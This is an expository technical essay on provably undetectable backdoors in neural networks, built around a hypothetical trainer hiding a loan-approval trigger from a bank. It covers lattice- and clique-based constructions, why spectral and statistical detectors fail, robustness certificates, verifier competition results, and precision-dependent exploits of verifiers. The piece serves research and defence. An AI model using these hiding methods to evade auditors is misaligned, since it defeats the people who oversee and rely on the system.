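If the verifier accepts at most 1% of backdoored networks, it can accept barely more than 1% of honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that their construction rules out efficient verifiers that are both complete and sound. A verifier can still be sound by rejecting every network, but that doesn't help the bank, which wants to end up with a classifier.

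This argument applies directly to a verifier that tries to certify that nobody planted a key. It applies to a verifier of robustness only if honestly trained random-feature networks are robust. If they aren't, a sound verifier should reject them, so a high rejection rate would not be a flaw in the verifier.

The result is also asymptotic. The advantage of any fixed efficient detector becomes negligible as n grows, but the result doesn't establish how large n must be before detection becomes impractical. A bank with a particular network would need an estimate of how much computation the best known attack would take at that size, as cryptographers provide when they recommend key lengths.

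### Why spectral detectors fail

Spectral detectors look for directions in which a set of vectors varies unusually. They compute the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. The matrix's eigenvalues give the variance along its main directions, and an unusually large one suggests hidden structure. These detectors catch many backdoors that attackers create by corrupting the training data, because the corrupted examples tend to stand out along one direction. Here the training data are clean, so an auditor would have to apply the method to the vectors gᵢ.

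The pancakes have almost the same variance along the secret direction as an ordinary Gaussian. They concentrate the Gaussian's smoothly spread mass into narrow bands, but the bands are so closely spaced that the mass moves only a short distance. In the units that Bruna and colleagues use, the variance changes by roughly L² · exp(−πL²), which is about 10⁻⁵³ for n = 10 and L = 2√10. The random error in an estimated variance shrinks only with the square root of the number of vectors, so the auditor would need a network with more than 10¹⁰⁰ neurons to notice the difference.

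The covariance test does work if the layers are far enough apart. Bruna and colleagues show that it solves the problem in about exp(L²) time, which is less than exponential in n when L grows more slowly than √n. Snoogle therefore has a second reason to keep the key at least 2√n long.

Looking at more complicated averages doesn't help much. A statistical-query algorithm has no access to individual vectors, but it can query the average of any function over the distribution and get an answer correct to within a chosen tolerance. Such algorithms include tests based on means, variances and higher moments. Bruna and colleagues prove that when L is of order √n or more, a statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to detect the pancakes, even if the answers are exponentially precise. This result requires no hardness assumption, but it covers only methods that work through averages.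 LLL manipulates individual vectors, so it falls outside the result, and the lattice hypothesis is still necessary.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor and ran six statistical tests, including a spectral one, to compare backdoored models with clean ones. They found no difference, but the dimensions they used were too small to show that detection is hard.

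### A second construction with ReLU neurons

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks of ReLU neurons, which are much more common than cosine neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An honest trainer draws the gᵢ from the standard Gaussian distribution and learns only a threshold from the data. The network averages the outputs of all its neurons and returns +1 if the average exceeds the threshold.

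Snoogle again changes only the gᵢ. It picks a secret direction v of length 1 with s non-zero entries and draws the vectors from a Gaussian distribution whose variance along v is 1 + θ instead of 1. To use the backdoor, it adds λv to an input for some number λ. The neurons are unusually sensitive to changes along v, so their average output rises above the threshold. This backdoor can only turn −1 into +1, which is the change a refused loan applicant wants.

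If ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ has standard deviation σ, the average ReLU output is σ/√(2π). For an input of length 1, σ is about 1 and the average is about 0.40. With θ = 1, λ = 2 and an input roughly at right angles to v, the variance rises to 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3 and the average is about 1.20. But in an honest network, adding any vector of length 2 at right angles to the input would already raise the average to 0.89. With this training method, the average depends mostly on the length of the input, so an attacker without a key can also raise it.

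Finding v is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting a direction of extra variance that involves only a few coordinates. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem. In that problem, a coin flip decides whether each pair among N people are friends. In the planted version, someone then secretly picks K of them and makes them all friends with one another. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the two versions apart when K is well below √N. The claim that the ReLU backdoor is hard to detect relies on this conjecture about random graphs, whereas the claim for the cosine backdoor relies on the worst-case hardness of lattice problems.

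The ReLU construction provides weaker secrecy. Planting a clique of K vertices in a random graph of N vertices slightly increases the total number of edges, so counting edges detects the clique with an advantage of order K²/N. This advantage tends to zero as N grows, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. A guarantee based on planted clique can therefore rule out reliable detectors without ruling out slightly informative ones.

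The other weakness is that the conditions on the trigger's size look too loose. Goldwasser and colleagues state the result for s equal to any power of d below √d, with θ bounded by a constant. With 10,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons, s = 10, θ = 1 and v spread evenly over its 10 nonzero coordinates, the weights attached to each of those coordinates have a variance of about 1.10. The variance for each of the other coordinates should be 1, and random variation will rarely push any of them above 1.07. An auditor could find most of the trigger positions by computing 10,000 variances.

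With s = 100, which is √d, the excess variance per coordinate drops to 0.01. This simple test no longer works because the typical random variation is larger, at 0.014. Snoogle could also hide a 10-coordinate trigger by making θ smaller, but it would then have to change the input more. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the construction, and they call it preliminary in the published version.

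Bogdanov and colleagues note that both constructions apply only to networks with one hidden layer. That layer also keeps the random weights the trainer drew at the start, which ordinary training would adjust.

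## What do the proofs assume about honestly trained models?

A backdoor can be undetectable only relative to a particular honest training algorithm, so how much Snoogle can hide depends on which algorithm it and the bank agree on. If the agreed algorithm makes no random choices and the bank has the training data, a detector can rerun the algorithm and compare the weights, and any difference exposes Snoogle. If the honest algorithm instead scrambles every model into unreadable code before delivery, the bank expects a model it can't read, and Snoogle can hide much more in it.

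### The claim about every robust algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues write that their argument against robustness verifiers holds for "any conceivable robust learning algorithm", including those that nobody has developed yet.

The argument applies only to algorithms that have an undetectable backdoor. If the verifier has only black-box access, the signature backdoor provides one for every algorithm, so the claim is correct under that backdoor's assumptions.

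If the verifier can read the weights, the theorem covers only networks with a single layer of random cosine features. The designer of a new robust algorithm would have no reason to think it had a white-box undetectable backdoor until someone constructed one, and for some algorithms that is impossible.

### Certificates and undetectable backdoors can't coexist

Suppose the honest algorithm returns each classifier with a certificate, which is a proof that the classifier has no adversarial example within distance r of any input in a stated set. An efficient algorithm, Check, reads the weights and the certificate, and accepts or rejects. Suppose also that Check is sound, meaning it never accepts a classifier that has such an adversarial example, and that it accepts at least 95% of honest classifiers.

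Take any proposed backdoor that changes inputs by at most r, in the same measure of distance, and works on at least one input in the set.

1. The trainer can move that input by at most r and reverse the backdoored classifier's output.
2. The backdoored classifier is therefore not robust at that input, so no valid certificate for it exists.
3. Check rejects the classifier, whatever certificate Snoogle submits with it.
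4. A detector that answers "backdoored" whenever Check rejects will flag every backdoored classifier and at most 5% of honest ones.

| advantage ≥ 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

So the backdoor is detectable. This argument uses no hardness assumption and shows that a good verifier rules out an undetectable backdoor. It is the contrapositive of Goldwasser and colleagues' argument that an undetectable backdoor rules out a good verifier. Neither argument tells us which of the two a given algorithm has.

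Certifiable algorithms exist, and a linear classifier is one example. It computes a score ⟨w, x⟩ + b and returns the sign. The distance from x to the decision boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of w. If the score is 6 and w has length 2, no change shorter than 3 can reverse the decision, and anyone with the weights can quickly confirm this. Whatever method Snoogle uses, it can't plant a backdoor that reverses the decision at that input with a smaller change. Larger networks can also be certified, but this takes far more computation.

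The verifier needs access to the certificate. Even if all honest classifiers are robust and short proofs of this exist, Check can't use those proofs if the trainer doesn't supply them and nobody can efficiently find them from the weights. A backdoor could then remain undetectable. The bank can address this by agreeing on a different honest algorithm, one that must return a certificate along with the model. To pass off a backdoored model, Snoogle would then have to forge a proof that the model is robust when it isn't.

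In practice, certificates rarely cover every input. Suppose honestly trained classifiers come with certificates for 90% of test applications. A backdoor that works on 30% of applications would leave at most 70% certifiable, and the bank would notice the drop. But a backdoor that works on only 5% could be confined to the uncertified 10%, leaving the certified share at 90%. Partial certificates therefore protect the bank much better against a backdoor that works for everyone than against one that works for a few customers.

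Robustness certificates also protect only against the kind of change they measure. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that a model with certified robustness against small changes is also robust against backdoors that work through equivalent changes. It adds that certification doesn't stop a backdoor that responds to something else, such as a physical object in a photograph, and that an attacker may get round it by using changes that are small in a different measure of distance.

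### Are the honest networks robust?

The white-box proof rules out certifying robustness only if honestly trained random-feature networks are robust. Goldwasser and colleagues give two reasons to hope they are. Some evidence suggests that random features resist attacks, and the trainer may choose the vote weights by a method that makes the vote certifiably robust.

The vote's robustness, however, is to changes in the neurons' outputs, while an attacker changes the application. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the vote total can't exceed about 71, but moving the input by 1 can move the list of neuron outputs by as much as 1,257. The guarantee about the vote therefore covers changes to the application of length at most 71/1,257, or about 0.06, which is much shorter than the same network's backdoor key, at length 20.

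Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that an outsider can do better than someone using the key in the backdoored networks, but they don't describe the attack.

If the lattice assumption holds, the same attack should work on honest networks. Anyone can check whether the attack has succeeded by measuring the change to the input and running the network twice, so the attack can serve as a detector that answers "backdoored" when it succeeds. If it succeeded on 99% of backdoored networks and 50% of honest ones, the detector's advantage would be 0.49, which the white-box theorem rules out. The attack's success rates on the two kinds of network must therefore be almost equal. This step is inferred from the two papers and appears in neither.

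A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Adding a fixed vector of length ℓ to the input of an honest network moves each inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation ℓ. On average, the neuron's new output keeps only a share exp(−2π²ℓ²) of the old one. At ℓ = 1/2 the share is 0.7%, so the new vote is almost unrelated to the old one and may well be the opposite. An attacker can keep trying such changes until one works. Each is 1/40 as long as the key and can be confined to a single coordinate, while the key changes 100. The calculation is rough because trained vote weights depend on the gᵢ.

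The experiments by Collins and colleagues are consistent with this. In a small backdoored network, a random fake key flipped 49% of predictions. If the tries were independent, ten random keys would all fail to flip a given prediction only about once in 800 cases. The network's accuracy was also modest, at about 68% with or without the backdoor.

This affects the comparison with ordinary adversarial examples, which Goldwasser and colleagues say need changes of about √d. Their figure comes from a geometric result that a random input almost always lies within about √d of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. That distance is an upper bound, so a particular classifier's boundary may be much closer.

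If honest random-feature networks are this fragile, the white-box theorem doesn't provide an example of a robust training algorithm whose robustness nobody can certify.

### Wrong flips and wrong collisions

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to build a backdoor that gives the trainer something outsiders can't get. They did so by changing the type of failure. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways for a model to go wrong when someone changes an input:

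| Failure | The right answer | The model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flip | stays the same | changes |
| Wrong collision | changes | stays the same |

Snoogle's altered digits cause a wrong flip. A wrong collision would occur if an approved applicant changed enough details to become a bad risk and the model still approved the loan.

Protection against one failure gives little protection against the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains this with linear maps. The danger of flips depends on the direction the map stretches most, and the danger of collisions on the directions it shrinks most or erases. These can vary independently. For example, a map that leaves the first coordinate alone and multiplies the second by 0.001 never makes a change larger, so small changes to the input stay small. But changing the second coordinate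 by 100 moves the output by only 0.1.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, the classifier was certified to give the correct answer and to keep giving it if each pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. The researchers then changed images within this limit so that human judges saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on 60% of the images produced by an automated method, and on only 12% of those made by hand. The certificate remained valid, but it guaranteed a constant answer on images where the right answer had changed.

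### The 2026 theorem

Bogdanov and colleagues presented their theorem at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. It covers networks of any depth that meet three constraints. The first layer has n inputs and m outputs.

- The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A of independent Gaussian numbers, with m smaller than n, and training leaves A unchanged.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The ratio between their greatest and least stretching is called the distortion.
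- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The attack depends on these constraints. A matrix with fewer rows than columns must map some different inputs to the same output, which is called a collision. If inputs could be any real numbers, anyone could find a collision by solving Az = 0, and a secret key would give no advantage. Restricting inputs to whole numbers of limited size makes collisions hard to find without the key. The limit on distortion ensures that the later layers preserve the planted collision and don't create easier ones.

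To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a key z whose n entries are each +1 or −1 at random. The trainer then draws each row of A from the Gaussian distribution, restricted to rows whose inner product with z is extremely close to zero, and does the rest of the training honestly. Since Az is almost zero, A(x + z) is almost the same as Ax for every x, so the network gives nearly the same output on x and x + z.

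The theorem bounds how different the backdoored networks are from honest ones in total variation distance. This is the greatest advantage that any detector can have, even with unlimited computing time. Ignoring constants and logarithms,

| total variation distance ≤ √(m/n) |

To measure what the trainer gains, Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of the backdoor. Call the distance between a network's outputs on two different inputs their gap. Then

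| strength = (smallest gap an efficient outsider can find) / (largest gap between x and x + z) |

A strength above 1 means that the key produces closer collisions than any efficient outsider can. The theorem guarantees, again ignoring constants and logarithms, that

| strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · distortion) |

The numerator of the strength relies on a hardness assumption. Suppose an outsider finds two inputs with a very small gap. Because the later layers can't shrink distances much, A must map the two inputs to nearly the same point. A therefore maps their difference, a vector of small whole numbers, close to zero. Finding such a vector for a random Gaussian matrix would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

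### A worked example

If n = 2,000 and m = 100, the bound on the distance is √(100/2,000), or about 0.22. If a verifier accepts 95% of honest networks, it can reject at most 5% + 22% = 27% of the backdoored ones, however much computing time it has.

If the later layers have no distortion, the strength is at least 2^(2,000/100)/√(2,000 × 100), which is 1,048,576/447, or about 2,300. Adding an arbitrary vector of +1s and −1s to an input moves the output by about 447, while adding the key moves it by at most about 0.0004. Under the hardness assumption, an efficient outsider can't find such a vector that moves the output by much less than 1.

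Distortion can quickly use up this margin. Many networks use the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, usually 0.01. With that factor, the theorem has to allow for a distortion of 100 from each such layer. One layer reduces the guaranteed strength to 23, and two reduce it to 0.23, which guarantees nothing. More compression easily makes up for this, since with n = 4,000 and the same m, the guaranteed strength before distortion is over a billion.

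A distance of 0.22 is also well above negligible, and part of it is easy to exploit. Forcing each row to be almost perpendicular to z removes one of its 2,000 directions of variation, which lowers the expected sum of the squared entries of A from 200,000 for an honest matrix to about 199,900 for a backdoored one. The standard deviation is about 632. A bank that computed this sum and chose the best threshold would have an advantage of about 0.06, which is nearly useless for judging one network. But if Snoogle had sold 1,000 networks with separately drawn matrices and keys, their average sum would be about five standard errors too low.

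Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a test of this kind always has an advantage of order √(m/n). Their backdoor therefore fails the 2022 definition of undetectability, which requires a negligible advantage. It meets a different standard, which covers even detectors with unlimited time but only requires their advantage to shrink towards zero as the network grows.

### Honest networks contain the same collisions

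A detector with unlimited time could search all possible keys and find z. Finding it wouldn't expose Snoogle, because an honest network has vectors like z too. In the example there are 2^2,000 vectors of +1s and −1s. For a vector to count as a key, all 100 entries of Az must fall in a narrow window around zero. Halving the window makes this 2^100 times less likely, so it takes about 20 halvings to bring the expected number of keys to around one. The window the trainer uses is about that narrow. The constants can be chosen so that a typical honest matrix has many keys.

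This also explains why planting a key changes the distribution so little. Planting multiplies each matrix's probability by a factor proportional to the number of keys it has. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that almost all matrices have nearly the same number of keys, so their probabilities hardly change.

The trainer's advantage is therefore knowing a collision. In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) had already measured the size of this advantage in honest Gaussian matrices. With n = 2,000, m = 100 and vectors whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, the best vector that exists should shrink about 3²⁰ (3.5 billion) times more than a typical one. The best efficient algorithm they found achieves a factor of about 4.5. Their lattice-based proof doesn't rule out efficient algorithms that do somewhat better, and their evidence against these covers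 only restricted kinds, such as those that read the matrix one column at a time and can't revise earlier choices.

A trainer can also use the key z honestly, by revealing it to prove that the network is theirs, since nobody else could have found it. A bank that caught a colliding pair could recover z by subtraction and use it as evidence that the key was planted.

In small tests by Bogdanov and colleagues, with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, planted keys gave gaps 190 to 390 million times smaller than those from the best vectors that three search algorithms could find. But these keys were much stronger than the theorem allows. Honestly generated matrices of that size almost certainly contain no keys this strong, so a detector with unlimited time could tell that one had been planted. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient detectors still couldn't.

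They also planted a backdoor in a network that takes 784-pixel pictures of clothing and has a first layer of 256 outputs. For those dimensions, the theorem's bound on the strength is about 0.02 even without distortion, so it provides no guarantee for the demonstration. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of classifying it. The distances between embeddings are meant to reflect how similar the pictures are. A final layer with ten outputs, one for each type of clothing, would compress the data again and break the limit on distortion.

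The practical harm of a collision is harder to judge than that of a wrong flip. Tramèr and colleagues count a collision as a failure only if the right answer changes, whereas Bogdanov and colleagues count any two different inputs with unusually close outputs. Changing every pixel of a photograph by 1 out of 255 is invisible and should not change the output. The trainer can make the difference visible by adding a multiple of z, as the researchers did with the clothing images, but the result looks like the same boot behind a layer of noise. On a form with 2,000 small whole-number answers, though, changing every answer by 1 could make the form describe a completely different applicant.

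A certificate against wrong flips doesn't address this failure. The limit on distortion already guarantees that the later layers can't stretch small changes too much, and backdoored and honest networks both satisfy it. Check would correctly accept both, because the key causes no flips. To exclude the backdoor, a certificate would have to prove that the network has no close collisions at all. Honest networks have them too, so no sound verifier could accept such a proof. Snoogle differs from an honest trainer in knowing where one of the collisions is, and the weights don't record that knowledge.

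## Can robustness be proved directly from the weights?

A linear classifier is easy to certify because its score can't change by more than the length of w for each unit the input moves. Other networks have a similar limit. A score s has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

| change in s ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ |

Suppose a loan classifier approves applications with a positive score, gives one application a score of 0.6, and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Reversing that approval means lowering the score by 0.6, which requires changing the application by at least 0.6/2 = 0.3, no matter who trained the model.

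A verifier can compute a valid L from the weights alone. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches distances by at most a computable factor, and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, never stretches them. The product of the layers' factors is therefore a valid L, but it is usually too large because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the direction the next layer stretches most.

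A toy network with one input and two ReLU neurons shows how much this can cost:

| s(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) |

For negative x, both neurons output 0 and the score is 0.25. For positive x, the score is 0.25 + x. The score never reaches 0, so no change to x can flip the decision. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, which certifies a radius of 0.25 at x = 0. The two layers' stretching factors are √5 and √2, and their product of about 3.16 certifies a radius of only 0.08. That certificate is correct, but a verifier that used it and required a radius of 0.1 would reject a network that has no adversarial examples.

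### Bounding the score over a region

Bound propagation does better by considering only the inputs in question. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the toy network's score stays positive for every x between −1 and 1. In interval propagation, the simplest version, the verifier carries the lowest and highest possible values through each layer.

1. The neurons receive 2x, which is between −2 and 2, and x, which is between −1 and 1.
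2. After the ReLU, their outputs are between 0 and 2, and between 0 and 1.
3. The score is therefore at least 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75.

This doesn't rule out a flip. The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's lowest output, which requires x ≤ 0, with the second neuron's highest output, which requires x = 1.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(2x) never falls below the line x/2. So the score is at least

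| 0.25 + x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = −0.25 |

The line x/2 is one of several valid choices. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the leading verification tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for the lines that give the best bound. In this example, no choice of lines gives a better bound than −0.25.

The verifier can finish the proof by branch and bound, which means splitting the problem and bounding each part separately. Both neurons switch on at x = 0, so the verifier splits the range there. From −1 to 0, both neurons output 0 and the score is 0.25. From 0 to 1, they output 2x and x, and the score is 0.25 + x, which is at least 0.25. The two cases cover the whole range, so no x between −1 and 1 flips the decision.

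If k neurons could each be on or off, the verifier might have to check 2ᵏ cases. It usually checks far fewer, because it splits a case only where the bound is still too weak.

### Worst-case and average-case hardness

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. Here the question is whether a region contains a bad input, and the bad input itself is the proof. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so an efficient algorithm for any of them would solve all the others. Whether such an algorithm exists is an open question, known as P versus NP.

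Verification is hard in general because any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a question about a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Let a network have one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons per variable can detect any input strictly between 0 and 1. Some input passes all these checks exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT problem. Edoardo Manino built 100 test cases for verifiers this way, 50 from solvable lists of clauses and 50 from unsolvable ones. Four tools got all 100 right in 2026.

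NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every efficient verifier fails on some networks, but those networks may be very different from the ones people train. The theorems on undetectable backdoors concern the average case, so they apply to the typical networks that one training procedure produces, not just to contrived ones.

The worst-case hardness shown by NP-completeness would be of little use to Snoogle on its own, because hiding a backdoor requires a way to produce hard networks on demand, each with a key. Cryptography provides that method. Suppose a verifier examines a region in which the signature backdoor has a trigger. The verifier can't correctly certify the region as robust, and to find a counterexample it would have to forge a signature. An efficient tool that can only prove bounds or exhibit counterexamples will therefore run out of time, although a person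 reading the weights might notice the signature check.

### What current verifiers can handle

In the annual competition VNN-COMP, the organisers run every verification tool on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must prove the property or find a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The remaining teams competed on 16 regular sets of instances and 9 additional ones. In 2026, 13 tools competed, and the regular track had 24 sets with 3,373 instances.

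α,β-CROWN won in both years. In the 2026 regular track it proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. It left 208 undecided, and the organisers marked one answer wrong. Its results varied widely:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
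| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the properties for VGG16, the largest network, allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, but transformers use more complicated functions than ReLU, and the team that proposed these instances had removed those that simple methods could settle. The overall success rate of 94% therefore depends on which instances the participants proposed.

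Vibecheck came second, deciding 3,108 instances with no answers marked wrong. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers by a method meant to make them easy to certify, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per classifier. About 5% of the 60,000 tasks (2,994) timed out. One pair of classifiers was tested against changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in every colour value. The smaller of them classified 83.5% of the unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0%. For the wider one, the figures were 85.4% and 60.3%.

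The wider network was proved robust on 60.3% of inputs and the smaller one on 66.0%, but the wider network also had more timeouts, 14.3% against 6.6%. If the networks were robust on every input that timed out, their shares would rise to 74.6% and 72.6%, so either network could be the more robust one. A dishonest trainer can also exploit timeouts by confining a backdoor to inputs where the verifier times out.

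One set of instances resembles a search for backdoors. The α,β-CROWN team planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Its own tool found 45 of them, Vibecheck found 39, and PyRAT, which came third overall, found 7. α,β-CROWN may have had an advantage because its team designed the test, but the spread shows how much the choice of verifier can matter.

### Rounding errors

All these bounds treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. Computers round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1,000 + 1) − 1,000 as 0, and (1,000 − 1,000) + 1 as 1. Real hardware keeps more digits, but parallel processors may add numbers in an order that varies from run to run.

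In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs that contradicted a supposedly exact verifier's claims that a network was robust. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) still counted only a few papers that took floating-point arithmetic into account.

More careful rounding inside the verifier solves only part of the problem. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish a verifier that correctly bounds the ideal network from one that correctly bounds the program people actually run. They altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the machine rather than the input. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another.

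The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the planted behaviour that depended on precision and the one that depended on the order of additions. The second never appeared in any of the eight computing environments they tried, but the rules of the arithmetic permitted it, so a sound verifier should have allowed for it.

A certificate excludes any backdoor that works within its region, but only for the function that the verifier analysed. Snoogle could deliver a network whose certificate is correct for the mathematical function but which misbehaves on the bank's computers. Verifying with exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the bank's computers would still round. Szász and colleagues expect that practical verifiers will need strong assumptions about the machine. If the bank fixes the precision, the rounding and the order of operations, then bound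 propagation that follows the same steps is sound for the program the bank runs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same issue for Lipschitz certificates.

The competition organisers had to change their rules for the same reason. They used to accept counterexamples that slightly exceeded a property's limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be marked correct. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses them by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since the reference computation also rounds.

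### What a certificate leaves out

Most certificates cover small regions around chosen inputs. Proofs for 10,000 test images don't cover a new image, and a proof for pixel changes of up to 2/255 doesn't cover changes of 3/255. Randomized smoothing can certify larger networks, but its guarantee applies to a noise-averaged version of the model, not the original.

When a network has few input variables, a verifier can sometimes check its entire input space. One set of 12 instances from 2026 concerned control systems with two to six input variables, and the properties had to hold across the entire range of states. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted the other six.

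A loan form with five numeric fields is about as small. The bank could ask for a proof that changing only the last digits of the requested amount never moves the score by more than some small δ. Such a proof would rule out Snoogle's digit trigger for every refused application whose score is more than δ below the threshold, but it wouldn't rule out a trigger in the applicant's age. Until its 2026 version, the competition's standard specification language couldn't express properties like this one, which compare two runs of the same network.

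Properties of language are harder to write down. Some of the 2026 instances concern two small classifiers of sentences, one of which is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points, and asked for a proof that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 instances, but proved only 418 and refuted 662. Even a proof may not cover every rewording, because one that nobody generated may fall outside the box. Nor does it show that the larger model represents the sentence properly.

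Nobody has a formula to give the verifier for a property such as "does not deceive". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to predict neural networks' behaviour from their structure, would use a second system in place of the formula. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) describe a "catastrophe detector" C that labels each output of a model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0). They suggest building C from several copies of a language model that investigate the output together. The statement "C(M(x)) = 0 for every input x" is formal, so a verifier could in principle try to prove it. However, any mistakes C makes would carry over to the proof, and the verifier would have to analyse C as well as M.

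### Can the trainer supply the proof?

Checking a proof can take much less computation than finding one. A long branch-and-bound search produces a list of cases with a bound for each. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the region and that each bound is correct. For the toy network, the list has two cases.

The list may be enormous, and some robust networks probably have no short proof of robustness in any form. A bad input is itself a short proof that a network is not robust. Robustness is the claim that no bad input exists, which is a coNP statement, meaning that its negation is in NP. If every true claim of this kind about ReLU networks had a short, efficiently checkable proof, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

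A particular trainer may still be able to provide a certificate, because the trainer chooses the network. The trainer can choose one that is easy to certify, as Kaulen did, though it will be somewhat less accurate. If the bank insists on a certificate, an honest trainer has to give up networks that are robust but hard to certify.

Proofs would also protect the bank against errors in the verifier. In the 2026 competition, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties held, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. The organisers counted all 200 answers as correct because no other tool produced a counterexample, though they had marked ten of ACT's answers on other networks as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The proposers of the vision-transformer set had removed most instances with known adversarial examples, and warned that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound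 tools. If each answer came with a proof, a simple checker could verify it. The organisers say requiring such proofs is a long-term goal.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* asks whether a weaker kind of evidence might always exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The paper's version concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a string of 3n bits, with no two inputs giving the same output. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

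For a circuit that behaves like a random shuffle, P would be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

| (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ) |

With n = 10, about 1,024 of roughly a million inputs should violate P, and the probability that none does is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have P for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

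The conjecture is that there is an efficient algorithm V that receives a circuit and a string of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice is meant to describe the structure that explains why the circuit has property P. It needn't be a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack P. If V had to reject every such circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC's version is much weaker, and ARC believes it for the reason Gowers gives, which is that something so unlikely must have an explanation.

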